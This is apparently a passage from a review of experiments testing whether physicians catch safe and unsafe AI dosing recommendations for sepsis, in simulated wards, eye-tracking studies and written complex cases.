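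Negotiation may be good medicine, but the estimated benefit of a recommendation no longer applies if the patient gets only part of it.

Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it was text alone. But they chose the program's treatment about 42 per cent of the time with every type of display, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen the recommendation. The explanations seem to have improved opinions of the program more than they changed decisions. This evidence is limited, because the study recorded only 24 decisions for each display and participants always saw the explanations last, after they had got used to the program.

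### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors reject bad advice. They wrote the unsafe advice themselves so that it would be clearly bad. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor got safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. In total, the doctors made 228 decisions, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

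Doctors prescribed doses for the next hour, saw the recommendation, and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
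|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing the advice | 57% | 36% |

Doctors would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 dangerous doses through. Festor and colleagues also give a higher figure of 92 per cent, which counts requests for senior help as successes because a senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose. But doctors had wanted help in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests came from general caution rather than from recognising a dangerous dose.

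The doctors also stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. Suppose a program gives unsafe advice once in 50 recommendations and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones and about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones, missing about three. Patients would lose much of any benefit from the program. Doctors might also be less alert in practice than in the simulation, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe.

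Senior doctors, with at least five years in intensive care, stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses and juniors stopped 79 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70 per cent of cases compared with 28 per cent for seniors. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two juniors who had stopped an unsafe dose then agreed to let it through.

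Unsafe advice shifted doctors' vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which helps only if a senior colleague is available.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. Next to each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

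- how far the recommended dose was ahead of the alternatives in estimated value;
- how the dose was predicted to change short-term mortality;
- which five measurements had mattered most;
- which three past patients had most influenced the program's training.

Doctors looked at the program's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but this could be chance in such a small group. Doctors didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often.

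Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations kept doctors from following bad advice. But the explanations had little chance of doing so, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. Nobody tested a message that no similar patient had received the dose, which might have worked better.

### Weak advice in complicated cases

An extreme dose is easier to notice than a plausible one that is wrong for a particular patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, published in October 2026, tested this harder case with 228 American critical-care physicians. Its program finds the 100 patients in MIMIC-IV most similar to the current one, compares 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate among the patients who received it. Unlike a reinforcement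 learning program, it does not plan later steps.

On past records, the program's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors', on a scale where survival is worth 15 and death −15. Among patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight categories, such as liver function and clotting, it was 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. That deficit could be due to chance, but the 6-point drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. There was no such drop among patients with high SOFA scores. Unlike the earlier comparisons by SOFA score, this one separates complicated patients from severely ill ones. It still relies on weighted importance sampling, and complicated patients aren't necessarily rare.

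For the experiment, the researchers described six complicated patients, including a 53-year-old woman with cirrhosis who had stopped producing urine. Five specialists who didn't see the program's advice rated every possible treatment from 1 to 7. A physician's decision counted as optimal if they chose the treatment with the highest rating for that patient. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice and withheld it for one case.

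| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians' decisions were far better than the single recommendation they were given. They also made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent interval 1.39 to 3.12). The difference was smaller in the preregistered analysis, which used the full ratings (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049). But no form of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice.

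The results of showing doctors a list of options to consider are discouraging for set-valued policies, which rely on doctors choosing well from such a list. Some doctors were confused when the list included opposing treatments. Lists of treatments to avoid were also risky, because when the program wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors who chose it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

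Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice. The increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations, which suggests some over-reliance. When the recommendation was poor, however, physicians seemed more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away.

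The researchers suggest that unexpected advice made physicians reconsider the patient, and several participants reported this. But choosing a treatment between their own plan and the program's recommendation worked partly because of where the best treatments lay in these six cases. If the recommendation for a rare patient is several steps from the right dose, a compromise could still be harmful.

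### Whether doctors could see that a dose had little support

None of these experiments compared recommendations based on many patients with recommendations based on few, so they can't show whether doctors would notice the difference. Most of the displays gave doctors little chance to notice it.

| Experiment | Participants | What the display showed about the data behind a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, written cases | 86 | Nothing alongside the program's advice |
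| Sivaraman and colleagues, AI Clinician interface | 24 | In one of four cases, how often clinicians had chosen each option |
| Festor and colleagues, simulated ward | 38 | Three influential past patients, but no count |
| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | 228 | With a single recommendation, a statement that it was based on 100 similar patients |

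The number in the last row could mislead a doctor. It is 100 for every patient, because the program always picks the 100 most similar patients, however different they are from the one being treated. It also doesn't show how many of them received the recommended plan, so the screen would look the same whether 60 did or only 12.

Sivaraman and colleagues charted how often clinicians had chosen each treatment, partly to indicate how much data there was, but participants tended to read the chart as a survey of their colleagues. One gave up a plan to restart vasopressors because few others had done so, while three worried that the chart would spread common mistakes. A low count can mean that doctors consider a treatment unwise or that the program has little data on it, and a display would have to make the second meaning explicit. Participants' trust in the program rarely changed with the type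 of patient.

A later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what a doctor treating a rare patient would need. It gave 25 doctors in specialist training several displays for complicated cases. One display listed the measurements on which a patient differed most from the 100 nearest patients. For the 28-year-old woman, it would probably put bilirubin near the top. Another showed how many of those 100 had received a given treatment plan, and gave no recommendation for plans that fewer than ten had received.

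The study was too small to show whether these displays help doctors reject bad advice, because it had only five or six decisions per case for each display. The researchers also tested each display only on the two cases where it had the most to show, which left out cases where the program had little to offer. Merely mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw none. So even a treatment shown with a low count might become more tempting.

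Doctors may not ask how confident the program is. Of the 158 physicians who left comments in the October 2026 experiment, only two asked about its confidence, while 23 wanted a causal explanation of the advice.

### What written cases and simulations leave out

Experiments like these may underestimate doctors in some ways. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound or from raising the patient's legs to test the response to fluid, but neither was possible on a screen. Doctors on a ward can also give a small dose and reassess within the hour, whereas in these experiments they made a single decision per patient.

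Other features probably make doctors look better than they would be in practice. The simulated ward had no time pressure or competing emergencies, and its doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the program on current patients. They might check an approved product's advice less carefully after it had been good for months. The participants were also volunteers, and most of the 228 American physicians worked in university hospitals and considered themselves experts in treating sepsis.

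The simulation's 83 per cent is an especially poor guide to rare patients. Its six cases were common forms of sepsis, such as pneumonia and urinary infection, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses used may have made bad advice easier to catch. Doctors have less experience to draw on when judging a dose for a rare patient. Such a case would also be hard to score, because a panel of specialists might not know the right dose either.
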